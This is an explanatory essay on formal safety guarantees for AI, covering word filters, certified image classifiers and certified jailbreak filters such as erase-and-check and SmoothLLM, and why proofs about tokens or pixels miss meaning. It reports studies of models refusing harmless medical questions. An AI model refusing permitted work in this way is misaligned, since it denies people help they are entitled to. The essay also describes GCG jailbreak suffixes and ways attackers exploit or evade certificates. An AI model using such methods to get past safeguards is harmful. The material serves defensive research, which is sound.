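# When safety guarantees cover tokens or inputs instead of meaning

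## What a safety guarantee says and what it leaves out

A safety guarantee for an AI system, also called a certificate, is a proved statement that some property holds in every case of a stated set, possibly with a stated probability of error. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, whereas testing a chatbot on a thousand questions only shows how it answered those questions. The strictest kind of guarantee comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or network has a stated property. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

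Researchers can prove narrower guarantees, such as that a particular image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels shift slightly, or that a language model's output always fits a given grammar. These guarantees cover things a program can count or measure, but the harms that motivate them, such as dangerous advice or a car misreading a road sign, depend on meaning. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a meeting of safety researchers in Philadelphia, formal verification often cannot deal with semantic properties (those that depend on what a text, image or program means or does), because such properties usually have no analytical form. The participants also had no single concise definition of safety, but they agreed that harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less damage than one that spills it in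 the home of a person who needs assistance.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Most guarantees have the form "given these assumptions, the property holds for every case in the covered set." Four questions are worth asking about each one: which inputs, outputs or datasets are in the covered set, what the property is, who or what decides whether a case has it, and what the assumptions are. The specification is the exact statement that a verifier has to prove.

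Suppose a company runs a health chatbot and wants it never to give dangerous advice. Its engineers list 500 banned words, including "overdose", "lethal" and "kill", and put a filter between the model and the user. If a draft reply contains no banned word, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with "I can't help with that." The engineers then prove that no user ever receives a banned word, because every reply is either a draft with no banned words or the replacement sentence, which also contains none. The proof doesn't depend on the model's size, its training or the prompt, so it holds for a determined attacker as well as an ordinary patient.

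Engineers can also build the ban into the way the model generates text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution P. For a set B of banned tokens, *(G)I-DLE* (2025) defines a new probability Q(x), which is 0 if x is in B and P(x) / (1 − P(B)) otherwise, where P(B) is the total probability of the banned tokens. A token with probability zero never appears, and the division makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

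| Part | What the engineers proved | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Covered set | Every draft the model could write, for any prompt | The same |
| Property | The reply contains none of 500 words | The reply gives no dangerous advice |
| Who or what decides | A string-matching routine | A competent doctor who knows the patient's situation |
| Assumptions | Every reply passes through the filter, and the filter runs as written | The same, and the doctor judges correctly |

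The absence of 500 words is a proxy property, which the engineers proved and which stands in for the harm that matters. Even this modest property has to be defined carefully. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies what happens when a prompt tells a model to avoid a word, defines "the word X" as a list of variants in lower, upper and capitalised form, with and without a leading space. That definition includes "Paris" but not "Parisian". The health company would have to settle the same points, and also decide whether to include plurals and misspellings.

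### Syntactic and semantic constraints

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard description of the difference between the two properties in the table. It treats the control of a model's inputs or outputs as a function on strings. The provider chooses a set P of permissible strings. The function returns a string x unchanged if x belongs to P, and otherwise replaces it with a string from P, such as a refusal. The health chatbot's filter is such a function.

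A provider can define P with syntactic or semantic constraints. A syntactic constraint applies to the string itself, such as Glukhov and colleagues' example that it contain no ethnic slur from a provided set. A semantic constraint applies to what the string conveys, for instance that it give no instructions for illegal activities. A program can check a syntactic constraint by looking for a pattern, but to check a semantic one it would have to work out what the recipient can learn from the text or do with it, which no algorithm can do in general when the text describes a program. A string can also satisfy every syntactic constraint and still carry the forbidden content, because a misspelled word keeps its meaning and so does an encrypted message for anyone who has the key.

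Developers often use another model to judge what a text means. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that constraints such as "not toxic" or "polite" are frequently expressed as a neural network that scores the text. Such a network is a checker, a procedure that labels a text harmful or harmless. Its miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it labels harmless. A proof that every output passes the checker guarantees only that the checker labels every output harmless, so the harmful texts that it misses remain possible.

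In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) is unusually open about what a guarantee leaves out. The paper distinguishes semantic verification, which would assert that a diagnosis or a legal brief is right, from computational verification, which asserts that an output meets a stated specification, and attempts only the second. When a certificate needs a judgement about language, such as whether two sentences are paraphrases, the paper treats that judgement as a named assumption that a machine-learning model or a person has to supply.

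### Harm that passes and harmless text that does not

The engineers proved that no reply contains a banned word, but the company wanted every reply to be safe. A reply can satisfy the theorem and still be dangerous. For example, "Take as many of these tablets as you need; the limit on the packet is only there for legal reasons" contains none of the 500 banned words but could put the reader in hospital. Safe replies can also contain banned words. If a user asks whether a mouthwash works against the bacteria that cause gum disease, and the draft reply is that it can kill many of them, the user receives the fixed refusal because "kill" is banned.

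A proxy can therefore miss harmful replies and forbid harmless ones. Adding words to the list cannot fix both problems, because each new word shrinks P. This may remove some harmful replies, but it can only increase the number of safe replies excluded. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that may answer only from a small collection of approved templates. People can check each template to ensure that P fits inside S, but the system then rejects many safe strings.

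In the party game Taboo, a player has to convey a target word without using the forbidden words on a card, so the game comes close to testing how much meaning a word ban misses. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models play it in Italian. Human readers still guessed the target from 38.10% of the descriptions when software blocked the forbidden words during generation, and from 23.44% when the models were only told to avoid them. Part of the difference may be because the software did not block the target word itself, which the models sometimes printed. The exact percentages are weak evidence because there were only eight annotators. A better indication of how much meaning a word ban lets through is that when people wrote careful clues for other cards, nearly always within the rules, their readers guessed the target 85% of the time.

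The same study also includes a case of the opposite error. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", roughly "what a misery". The software split the phrase into parts, including the Italian words for "for" and "the", and blocked every token that shared a prefix with them. This removed 2,171 tokens from the model's vocabulary, including the beginnings of ordinary, unrelated words.

Lists of forbidden patterns also do poorly for software agents. Koomullil injected unsafe actions into an agent's work on a test file system. A list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28% of them, while a gate that checked each action against formally stated conditions blocked 67% and blocked no harmless actions. The remaining 33% got past the gate because its conditions were too narrow, and the log showed which clauses needed extending.

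Models are known to refuse harmless medical questions, and researchers write test questions to provoke this fault. *CLINIC* (2025) builds safe questions around alarming wording, such as "kill bacteria" or opioid use in palliative care. Current models do refuse some legitimate medical questions. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about patient care, and Claude Fable 5 refused 3. The rate can be far higher on other material. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%, including some on old examination questions. The study could not find the cause. The refusals followed a finer pattern than any variable it measured, so a simple word list is an unlikely explanation,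 and systems with much subtler controls evidently make the same error.

### Worst and average cases, sound and complete methods

A worst-case guarantee holds for every member of the covered set, including any that an attacker might choose. An average-case guarantee assumes a probability distribution over the cases and limits how often the property fails, or how badly it fails on average. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that a good average can hide rare, severe failures. An average-case guarantee also no longer applies when real inputs stop resembling the assumed distribution.

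The banned-word theorem is a worst-case guarantee. Suppose doctors also read 10,000 of the chatbot's replies, drawn at random, and find no dangerous advice. The company can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of replies contain dangerous advice, as long as the doctors judge correctly and future conversations resemble the sample. This claim is much weaker in form than the theorem, but it is about dangerous advice, so the company might reasonably value it more.

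A method is sound if it never certifies a case in which the specification fails, and complete if it certifies every case in which the specification holds. The developers of PyRAT, a tool covered in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), describe it as sound and complete for a common type of network, given enough time. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a control on a model's output sound if every output satisfies the constraint, and complete if every string that satisfies the constraint remains possible.

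The health chatbot's filter is sound and complete because it stops every draft that contains a listed word and passes every other draft. It still delivers the harmful advice about the tablets and withholds the harmless answer about the mouthwash. Soundness and completeness only describe whether a method meets its specification, so a method can have both even if the specification describes harm poorly.

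### Three complaints about a proof

*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an article on software verification in the newsletter Computer Things, explains that someone who objects that a "proved" system went wrong may be objecting to the proof, the assumptions or the properties.

Proof-checking programs rarely accept a faulty proof, but it does happen. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, showed a few lines that the proof checker Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. The lines exploited a disagreement inside Lean about what a text operation returns: the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole text. Anything can be proved from that contradiction. The bug was outside Lean's core checker and affected only proofs that trust the compiler,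 and the developers fixed it within days. Verifiers for neural networks have bugs too. At the 2025 competition for these tools, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55, 5 and 2 wrong results or missing counterexamples for three of the seven tools, each of which had verified more than a thousand instances.

In other cases the proof is correct but one of its assumptions is false. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, because the proofs concerned exact arithmetic and deployed networks use rounded numbers. An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a more ordinary case, in which an AI agent put a verified compression program through 105 million test runs.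 The agent found no memory error in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean proof assumes is correct.

A guarantee can also cover the wrong property, even when the proof and the assumptions are fine. For example, a small program called leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width, and several programmers have proved their versions correct. Luke Plant's *Breaking “provably correct” Leftpad* tested some of these versions by padding a single Hebrew letter with its vowel marks to a width of ten. The result should have nine dashes, but the verified Lean version produced six. Its theorem concerns the number of code points, which are the entries in Unicode, the standard list of characters and marks for computer text. The letter and its marks are four separate code points, so the program added only six dashes.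 Computer Things calls the proved property "a rough proxy" for the wanted one, and asks how anyone would write "people will perceive the output as being visually aligned" in mathematics.

Some properties are wrong because someone made a mistake in writing them down. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found serious mistakes in the specifications of verified Amazon code, and its report of one led to a wide audit of related libraries. The engineers could correct the specifications because they knew what they had meant to write. The health company cannot do the same with its list, because nobody has a formula for dangerous advice to compare it with. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes the general point that the user is the only authority on whether a software specification is right. Better proof checkers and more faithful hardware would address the complaints about proofs and assumptions,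 but they would not fix a wrong property.

The line between a wrong property and a false assumption is not sharp, as Computer Things concedes. The health company's engineers could add to their theorem the assumption that dangerous advice always contains a listed word, and then truthfully announce a proof that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice. The mathematics would be just as good as before, but the doubtful step would now be written down, so any doctor could read it and reject it.

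## Certified image classifiers: guarantees about small changes in pixels

A certified image classifier comes with a proof that its answer for a given picture stays the same if the pixels change slightly. Researchers wanted such proofs because ordinary classifiers are easy to fool. An attacker can usually make a classifier mislabel a photograph through changes too small for people to see, producing what researchers call an adversarial example. Many early defences stopped known attacks but failed against new ones, whereas a proof can cover every attack up to a given size.

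"Size" here means a distance between lists of numbers. The proof would be about what a picture shows only if the small changes were exactly those that preserve its meaning, but a small change can alter the meaning and a large one can leave it intact.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing is the most widely used way to certify large image classifiers. Most later work builds on the version in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), three for each pixel. The length of a change to the image is its ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these numbers. The method has four steps.

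1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise to every number in each copy. The standard deviation of the noise is σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on every copy and take the most common answer. This majority vote is a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to it and not to the ordinary one.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound pA on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and an upper bound pB on the probability for any other label.
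4. Compute the certified radius, r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image in the ball of this radius around the original, which contains all images whose difference from the original has a length of less than 0.64.

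The proof uses the worst classifier that fits the vote counts. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by some change δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the old and new clouds overlap. We know only that the ordinary classifier gives the winning label to at least 90% of the old cloud. The worst classifier with that property puts all its other answers beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, on the side the attacker is moving towards. The winning label then keeps a share of Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ) of the new cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. For a change of length 0.3, the share is still 75%. At 0.64 it falls to 50%, and the label could lose the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger ball from the vote shares alone, because for any longer change some classifier with the same shares would switch its answer.

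The theorem assumes nothing about the ordinary classifier, so it applies to networks of any size or design. Nobody can calculate a large network's vote shares exactly, so they have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 are enough to support pA = 0.9. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Even when every copy gets the same label, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of only about 4σ.

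More noise allows larger certified radii but also obscures the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The one with σ = 1.00 labelled 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

### Length and meaning

Adding 0.01 to every value in a 224×224 photograph brightens it by about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which nobody would notice. But the length of this change is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. That is six times the radius in the worked example and almost twice the largest radius that 100,000 samples could certify with σ = 0.5. Even brightening every value by one step has a length of 1.5. A uniform brightening stays within the ball of radius 0.64 only if it adds less than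 0.0017 to each value, which is less than half a step.

The distance adds up changes over the whole picture, so a faint change everywhere can produce the same distance as a drastic change in one place. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which produced a distance of 19. Adding 0.05 to every color value of a 224×224 image produces about the same distance.

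| Change to a 224×224 colour image | Length |
|---|---|
| Edge of the certified ball in the worked example | 0.64 |
| Every value rises by one step out of 255 | 1.5 |
| Every value rises by 0.01 | 3.9 |
| A 20×20-pixel sticker changes each value it covers by 0.5 | 17 |
| A pineapple replaces the goldfinch | 19 |
| Every value rises by 0.05 | 19 |

A change inside a certified ball can also alter what the image depicts. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used a classifier that other researchers had certified under a different distance, the largest change in any single pixel. For 87% of the test digits, the classifier provably kept the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues then altered digits within that limit, to make a 3 look like a 5, for example, and asked people to label the results. People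 gave a new label to 88% of the digits altered by hand and 37% of those altered by a program. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits and 60% of the program-altered ones. The guarantee itself causes these errors, because a classifier certified to answer "3" everywhere in the ball must do so even where the ball contains a 5.

This second problem depends on the size of the ball. A limit of 0.4 lets an attacker change every pixel by two fifths of the full range, and researchers can certify balls that large only on very simple images. The certified radii for photographs are much smaller than the length of the pineapple change, so for now the covered set is usually much too small, not too large. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on photographs if classifiers ever become robust over larger distances.

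A certificate that used a distance aligned with meaning would require solving the problem that the classifier is there to solve. Such a distance would always put two pictures of the same thing closer together than two pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label every new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

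### A certified answer can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the certified radius is a bound on the distance to the nearest change of class. Papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the two differ when the classifier is already wrong. If an attacker has altered an image of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it "speed limit", the certificate may measure how far the altered image is from being recognised as a stop sign again, and a large radius would mean that small changes to the pixels won't correct the error.

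An extreme example is a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same answer, with a fixed probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5 and the remaining 0.25 on one other label, the formula gives every image a valid certificate with a radius of 0.34, even though the classifier is useless.

Researchers avoid this problem in their own tests by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified. The constant classifier would score about 0.1% on ImageNet. But calculating certified accuracy requires the true labels, and a company that runs the classifier on new images has only the classifier's answer and a radius for each image.

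In practice, many certified answers are wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested a vision transformer, a recent type of network, on ImageNet. At radius 0.25, the network's answers were certified on 79.0% of the images but both certified and correct on only 55.2%, so about three in ten certified answers were wrong by ImageNet's labels. At radius 0.75, about two in ten were wrong. A larger radius is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this pattern.

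An attacker can obtain a large certified radius for a wrong label. In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein's *Breaking certified defenses* presented an altered ImageNet photograph that still looked natural. A smoothed classifier mislabelled it with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. A user who accepted only answers with a radius above 0.2 would have trusted the altered photograph and rejected the genuine one. The alteration was large in ℓ2 distance, so the altered photograph lay outside the original's ball. The result therefore contradicted no theorem, and Ghiasi and colleagues say that the certificate remained technically correct. The attack did not always produce such large radii. On ImageNet, the average radius of the altered images was slightly larger than that of natural images at the lowest noise level, but clearly smaller at the two higher levels.

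Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently be more "security theater" than security. They add that certificates can help an attacker who can see them, because each one marks a region where the predicted class stays the same, and the attacker can skip that region when searching for an input that changes the class.

### Robustness as a minimum requirement

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend these certificates in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, though they concede that real attackers need not stay inside a ball. (ℓp is the family of distances that includes ℓ2.) They regard resistance to small pixel changes as a minimal requirement for any classifier in a security-critical system. If meaningless noise changes the answer, the classifier must be relying on something that people would not accept as a reason. They also doubt that anyone could formally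 specify when two images are similar in meaning. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and the certificate would then be unsound.

They also explain how a certificate protects a user. Suppose a system checks every incoming image and answers only if it can certify that its answer is the same for every image within a radius ε. If an attacker has changed the image by less than ε and the check succeeds, the answer must be the same as for the original image, so the attack has failed. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning, but the two papers differ over how much it matters, because it covers only attackers who stay within ε, and the system cannot detect whether they have.

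Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on ordinary images is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size up to ε, provided that the true label never changes within ε of an ordinary image and that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. They need to assume that no change of size up to ε alters an image's meaning, because otherwise an unchanged answer could be wrong. This assumption is reasonable for photographs at the small radii that researchers can certify today. It is false for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.4, where an allowed change can turn a 3 into a 5 and a certified classifier meets the requirement by still calling it a 3.

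The defence is convincing for small radii, because a classifier whose answer depends on invisible noise has a fault. But a minimum requirement should also be achievable without a large loss of accuracy, and smoothing with enough noise to certify a radius of 3 left the 2019 classifier correct on only 44% of ordinary photographs. Mangal and colleagues reply that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in theory, since a function that is both perfectly accurate and robust exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, but the proof that it exists does not include a method for training it.

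Meeting the requirement also doesn't guarantee protection against some attacks that people have already carried out. Mangal and colleagues themselves mention patches that make a vehicle misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The 20×20-pixel sticker in the table has a length of 17, which is far outside any ball that researchers certify for photographs. The requirement is only a minimum, so such attacks don't refute it, but a carmaker can learn little about stickers from the word "certified". Cullen and colleagues fear that the word will still persuade users to drop other precautions, in which case partial protection could make a system less secure. That is a prediction about human behaviour, and they call for research on how users understand such claims.

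### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

If the ball leaves out harmless brightening, a classifier can be certified against brightening directly. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) does this for a list of named transformations. It describes each change by a few parameters, such as an angle or an amount of brightness, and certifies a range of parameters instead of a ball in pixel space. Adding 0.4 to every value changes the brightness parameter by only 0.4, although the ℓ2 length of the change is 155.

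To certify a classifier against blur, the method blurs the image by many random amounts instead of adding pixel noise, then takes the classifier's majority answer. Blurring an image twice is the same as blurring it once by the sum of the two amounts, if the amounts are measured suitably. An attacker who blurs the image first therefore only shifts the distribution of random blurs. The proof can compare the old and new distributions much as Cohen's proof compares two distributions of noisy images. The method handles changes in brightness and shifts of the image similarly.

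Rotation is harder because a computer has to estimate new pixel values when it turns an image, so turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30 degrees once. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many sample angles and use ordinary pixel noise to certify a ball around each result. They prove that every angle in between gives an image inside one of these balls. If the classifier gives the same label at every sample angle, that label holds for the whole range.

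The table compares their certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images with an undefended classifier's accuracy under the adaptive attacks they tried. The undefended classifier was correct on 74.4% of the unaltered images.

| Transformation and range | Certified accuracy | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
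| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, up to 30% either way | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation up to 30° with brightness up to 20% | 26.8% | 21.2% |

The gain for brightness is large, and pixel certificates do not cover this kind of change. The results for rotation and scaling are less encouraging. The rotation classifier labelled 46.2% of unrotated images correctly, and its guaranteed accuracy is lower than the undefended network's accuracy under attack. This comparison slightly favours the undefended network, because a stronger attack might lower its accuracy, while no rotation in the certified range can lower the guaranteed accuracy. Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

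Such a certificate covers only the transformations and ranges it lists. Certificates for rotation and for brightness do not cover a picture that is both rotated and brighter, so Li and colleagues had to prove a guarantee for that combination separately. For changes outside the list, they could test a classifier but not certify it. On a standard set of ImageNet photographs heavily corrupted by effects such as fog, snow and frost, a classifier trained for a combination of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast was right 21.9% of the time. The undefended network scored 18.3%, and a network trained with AugMix, a method that offers no certificate, scored 25.7%.

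People also have to choose the list of transformations. Li and colleagues call these transformations "semantic" because a car rotated by ten degrees is still a car, but that is the researchers' judgement and not part of the proof. The judgement also depends on the task. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and an arrow on a road sign gives a different instruction after a quarter turn. A longer list, or a generative model that defines the permitted changes, would include more of the alterations that people consider harmless, but somebody would still have to decide, outside the theorem, which changes those are.

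### Radii and costs in 2025 and 2026

Certified radii for photographs remain small. For a ResNet-50, an older standard network, with σ = 0.5, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 47.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at 0.75. Their vision transformer, applied after a diffusion model removes the noise, reaches 51.6% and 48.2% at the same radii. These results are for one noise level and are not the best reported, but even a radius of 0.75 is only half the length of the one-step brightening.

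No single noise level suits both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to choose a noise level for each image and a second to classify it. The certificate holds within the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of noise and one for the label. The paper reports gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation.

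Computation was already the main obstacle to everyday use. The 2019 procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying all 50,000 test images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. They train a second network to predict the vote shares directly, so that one run replaces up to 10,000. From each prediction they subtract a safety margin, set by comparing the network's predictions with real vote counts on separate images. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and the method saves computation overall, including training, after about 100,000 images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from replacing the network with a linear approximation around each image.

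Some of the reduction in computation comes from a weaker guarantee. The margin in Park and colleagues' method is reliable with high probability for a new image drawn from the same distribution as the comparison images, but an attacker's image may not come from that distribution. Zargarbashi and colleagues address this by requiring only the unaltered originals to resemble the comparison images. Their check needs 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, but it gives an average-case guarantee over many images instead of a worst-case guarantee for each one. On average, the system approves an answer changed by an attack within the ball for at most 5% of images, though the rate can be higher for a particular class. Using fewer runs also lowers the ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 47.6% to 28.0%.

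Other methods avoid sampling and its chance of error. Some use bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through the network. Others build a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than its input does. If the network's top two scores differ by m, no input change shorter than m/√2 can reverse their order, so a single run gives both an answer and a certificate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the larger model has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, against 56.1% for the smoothed ResNet-50.

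These certificates also depend on the correctness of the program that computes them. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in an earlier published certifier, which miscalculated how much the output of a network with very small weights could change. Someone who chose a model's initial weights could exploit the bug to make the certifier accept non-robust answers as robust, even after the user had trained the model for robustness.

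## Certified prompt filters: guarantees about inserted or edited tokens

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get an answer by adding text to a request or rewording it. Researchers call this a jailbreak. In 2023, a program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) automated one kind of jailbreak by searching for strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply when added to the end of a request. A certified prompt filter comes with a proof that such additions cannot hide a harmful request from the filter if they stay below a stated size.

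The size of a change is measured in tokens or characters. Unlike someone who alters a photograph, someone typing to a chatbot doesn't need to hide the change from anyone, and the added text can be longer than the request itself.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these filters, erase-and-check. It uses a checker and a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. The simplest version runs the checker on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. If the checker labels any of these texts harmful, the filter rejects the prompt.

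To prove the guarantee, suppose the checker labels a request P harmful and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it. One of the erasures removes exactly those tokens and leaves P, so the filter rejects the prompt.

If the checker labels P harmful, the proof holds whatever the added tokens are and however the attacker found them, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kumar and colleagues report that the filter "certifiably detects 92% of harmful prompts" with suffixes of 20 tokens. This figure comes from running the checker, a Llama 2 model instructed to classify prompts, on 520 unaltered harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. It labelled 92% of them harmful, and by the theorem, the filter does at least as well on the same requests with any suffix of up to d tokens. A second checker, a small network trained for the task, recognised all 120 of its test requests,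 so its certified accuracy is 100%. Its training examples came from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of request.

The 92% is therefore an ordinary accuracy figure, and the theorem guarantees that a suffix cannot lower it. A checker that labelled every text harmful would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the error rate on harmless prompts matters just as much, and no theorem covers that rate. With d = 20 and either checker, the filter accepted at least 97% of harmless test prompts. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, which measured how often models followed harmless instructions correctly. Adding erase-and-check reduced the rate from 38.1% to 19.3% for Vicuna, a small open model, and from 63.2% to 47.2% for GPT-3.5.

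Every erasure adds a chance that the checker will mistakenly reject a harmless prompt. Some false alarms follow from the theorem itself. For example, a version of the filter that also erases tokens from the middle of a prompt can cut five consecutive words from "How can I kill the weeds between me and my neighbour?" to leave "How can I kill my neighbour?" If the checker labels the shorter question harmful, the filter must reject the original too, because the proof treats every insertion as a possible attack.

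The number of texts to check depends on where the added tokens may be. The table gives the numbers for a prompt of n = 100 tokens and d = 20.

| Position of the added tokens | Growth in the number of checks | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | d | 21 |
| One block anywhere | nd | 1,811 |
| Two blocks anywhere, up to 20 tokens each | (nd)² | More than a million |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

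The scattered case is impractical for all but a few tokens. Even with the small checker, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to allow for six scattered tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for two. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so this limit may have mattered little at the time. In all these cases, the guarantee holds only if the original request remains in the prompt word for word. The paper lists changes to the request itself as future work.

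### SmoothLLM and its assumption about attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead bases its defence on randomized smoothing. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, changes a random q% of the characters in each copy and sends every copy to the model. A checker then labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the user receives a reply that agrees with the majority.

Unlike the smoothing theorem for images, the guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that the attack is fragile. More precisely, it assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if k or more characters of the suffix change, and succeeds otherwise. Let α be the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix in one copy. The defence succeeds if this happens in at least half of the copies, which has probability

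Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N.

For example, the average attack that Robey and colleagues generated against Llama 2 was 168 characters long, with 95 of them in the suffix. With q = 10%, the defence changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k = 8, α is about 0.78, and voting over ten copies raises the defence's probability of success to 99%. But if the attack still works after 16 changes, k is at least 17, and both α and the guaranteed probability are zero.

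So k describes how much random damage the attack can take, which a defender cannot know for a new attack. It is not a certified radius, because it does not limit what the attacker may write. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and support it with data on GCG, which succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Changing 10% of the suffix's characters brought these rates below 1% for some types of change.

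Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption more closely. They generated attacks on the same two models from 500 harmful requests and measured how often the attacks still worked as they changed more characters. The success rate fell quickly at first but levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted curve for k scattered changes is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, so the predicted success rate never falls below 1.3%. For changes in one continuous block, the predicted minimum is 4.3%.

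The original assumption is wrong in both directions. Attacks sometimes fail after fewer than k changes, so the guarantee understates the protection, and sometimes still work after more than k, so it overstates it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead assume that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. In their example, a company accepts ε = 0.05, which gives k = 6 on the curve, and ten copies are enough to stop the attack with a probability of at least 95%.

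This version is more realistic, but the formula requires the value of ε for the particular attack, and the curve gives only an average over many attacks. Suppose 19 out of 20 attacks always fail after six changes and the other always succeeds. The average success rate is 5%, but all ten copies of the surviving attack succeed, so voting does not help against it. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

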